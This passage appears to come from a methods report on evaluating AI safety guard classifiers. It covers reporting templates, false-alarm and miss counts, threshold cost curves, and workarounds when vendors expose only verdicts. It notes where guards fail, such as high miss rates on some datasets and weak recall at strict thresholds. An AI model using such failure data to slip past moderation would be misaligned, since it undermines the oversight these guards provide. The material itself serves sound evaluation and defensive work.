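| Test mix | Sources, languages, share of harmful items, definition of harm and any check of the labels | Seven English datasets, half harmful, with each dataset's own definition |
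| Item-level scores | The unrounded log-odds and the label for every item | Scores and labels released |
| Error counts | False alarms and misses at the default threshold, with intervals | About 130 of 700 benign items flagged (16% to 21%) and 61 of 700 harmful items missed (7% to 11%) |
| Cost across the stated range of θ | Actual and minimum normalised cost at several values of θ | Actual cost 0.27 at θ = 0; other values need the item-level scores |
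| Recall at low false-alarm rates | Recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with the number of benign items behind each | Too few benign items to measure either rate well |

Results on the test mix should also be reported for each dataset, because averages can hide large differences. OLMo misses 94% of harmful items from BeaverTails, a set of prompts with answers, but 16% from XSTest. The average of 54% is of little use to a deployer whose traffic resembles one of these sets.

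Item-level scores let readers calculate any metric in the template for their own θ and compare two models item by item, which is more precise than comparing two separate error rates. If licences forbid republishing the text, the evaluator can instead release item numbers, labels and model outputs, as Hu did.

The figures from Bachar and colleagues show why error counts matter. For GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's moderation set, they report a cost of $127 without review and $38 when their method chooses which verdicts to review. But their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. They report 135 errors and 148 reviews, but not how many of the errors were among the reviewed verdicts. The $38 figure implies about 95. Without the double counting, the 148 reviews and the roughly 40 remaining errors cost about $127, so the method saves nothing at this threshold. A different threshold might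 save money, but readers would need the item-level results to find it.

For the cost curves, the evaluator calculates actual cost from the guard's unmodified scores. If a recalibrated version is also available, it should have its own curve, calculated on items not used for recalibration. The evaluator should mark the parts of each curve that are based on fewer than 30 false alarms or fewer than 30 misses. With 700 benign items, there are fewer than 30 false alarms when the false-alarm rate is below about 4%.

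Measuring recall at a strict false-alarm limit requires an even larger test. At a 1% limit, the threshold would depend on seven of the 700 benign items, and seven false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. Wrong labels can also distort the result, since a perfect guard would appear to have a 1% false-alarm rate if 1% of the "benign" items were really harmful. This part of the template is still worth the effort because it can reveal failures that don't show up in other figures, such as that of the reasoning guard that kept only a tenth of its recall in Na's test.

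Hu found that just 100 items per dataset are enough to reproduce the full ranking of the five officially ranked models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and benign items. But these models' scores are far apart, and the ranking is for a single threshold, so the result doesn't justify using such a small test for strict thresholds or closely matched guards.

### When the interface hides the scores

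Many vendors would object that their products don't provide scores. According to Microsoft's documentation, Prompt Shields, which detects attacks in prompts and documents, outputs only true or false. For Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists four confidence levels for each category of harm: none, low, medium and high. Customers can choose to block only items rated high, those rated medium or high, or everything rated above none, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

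An evaluator can treat these levels as a score with four values and calculate an LLR for each. Suppose a test gives these hypothetical results:

| Confidence level | Share of harmful items | Share of benign items | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% | −2.9 |
| Low | 15% | 6% | 0.9 |
| Medium | 20% | 3.5% | 1.7 |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 4.8 |

The public chatbot, with an LLR threshold of 4.6, should block only the "high" level. The children's service and the review queue should act on every level above "none". Operators of all three can decide based on costs without a numerical score from the vendor, but the chatbot's operator couldn't set a stricter threshold if one were needed. The evaluator would need about 6,000 benign items to observe 30 false alarms at the "high" level.

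An evaluator who computes scores from an open model's verdict words should check which word each probability belongs to. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards adapted to a local language and culture, uses the log-probability of the first output word, whichever word the model chose. If that word is "safe" with a probability of 0.9, the evaluator has to convert it to a harm score of about 0.1 before ranking the items.

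An evaluator can ask a closed general-purpose model to state its confidence. In Hu's tests, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probability of the verdict for all six models, with an ECE of 4.0% for OLMo and 8.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. But it was worse at ranking errors for all six, and a scale from 1 to 10 produces many ties.

Faulkner and colleagues propose another approach for services where privacy rules prevent people from reading users' inputs. A separate model estimates whether each of the guard's verdicts is correct. In one version, GPT-5.4 receives the input, the verdict and ten labelled examples from other datasets. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the best version judged 82.7% of verdicts correctly, compared with 69% for assuming that every verdict is right. For a yes-or-no question, predicting that a verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. The guard and the separate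 model together are therefore a second guard that is 82.7% accurate and needs the same tests as the first. GPT-5.4 didn't provide probabilities for its answers either.

The vendor can solve the problem more easily by publishing scores for a fixed test set, even if its interface returns only verdicts. Scores for a fixed set of old items would be far less useful to attackers than live scores, which a vendor may worry they would use to refine their prompts. OpenAI already returns scores from its moderation service, so that worry isn't decisive even for live traffic. If a vendor publishes only verdicts, the evaluator should report the error counts and plot their cost across the range of θ, without claiming to have tested other thresholds.

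### When a buyer wants one number

A buyer comparing ten guards will probably not read ten sets of curves. If the buyer knows its prevalence and cost ratio, the best single number is the normalised actual cost at the buyer's θ. If the buyer will recalibrate or tune the threshold, the best number is the minimum cost instead.

A buyer who knows only a range for θ can rank moderators by their highest normalised cost within it. For the earlier school vendor, whose θ runs from −1.4 to 1.4, the tested verdicts have a highest cost of about 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B, 1.2 for Gemma and 2.3 for OLMo. Of the six general-purpose models, only Qwen2.5-32B stays below 1 throughout the range.

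A public leaderboard has no particular buyer, so its maintainers have to choose a range and print it next to the score. They should also let readers change the range, which only requires recalculating the score from the item-level scores.
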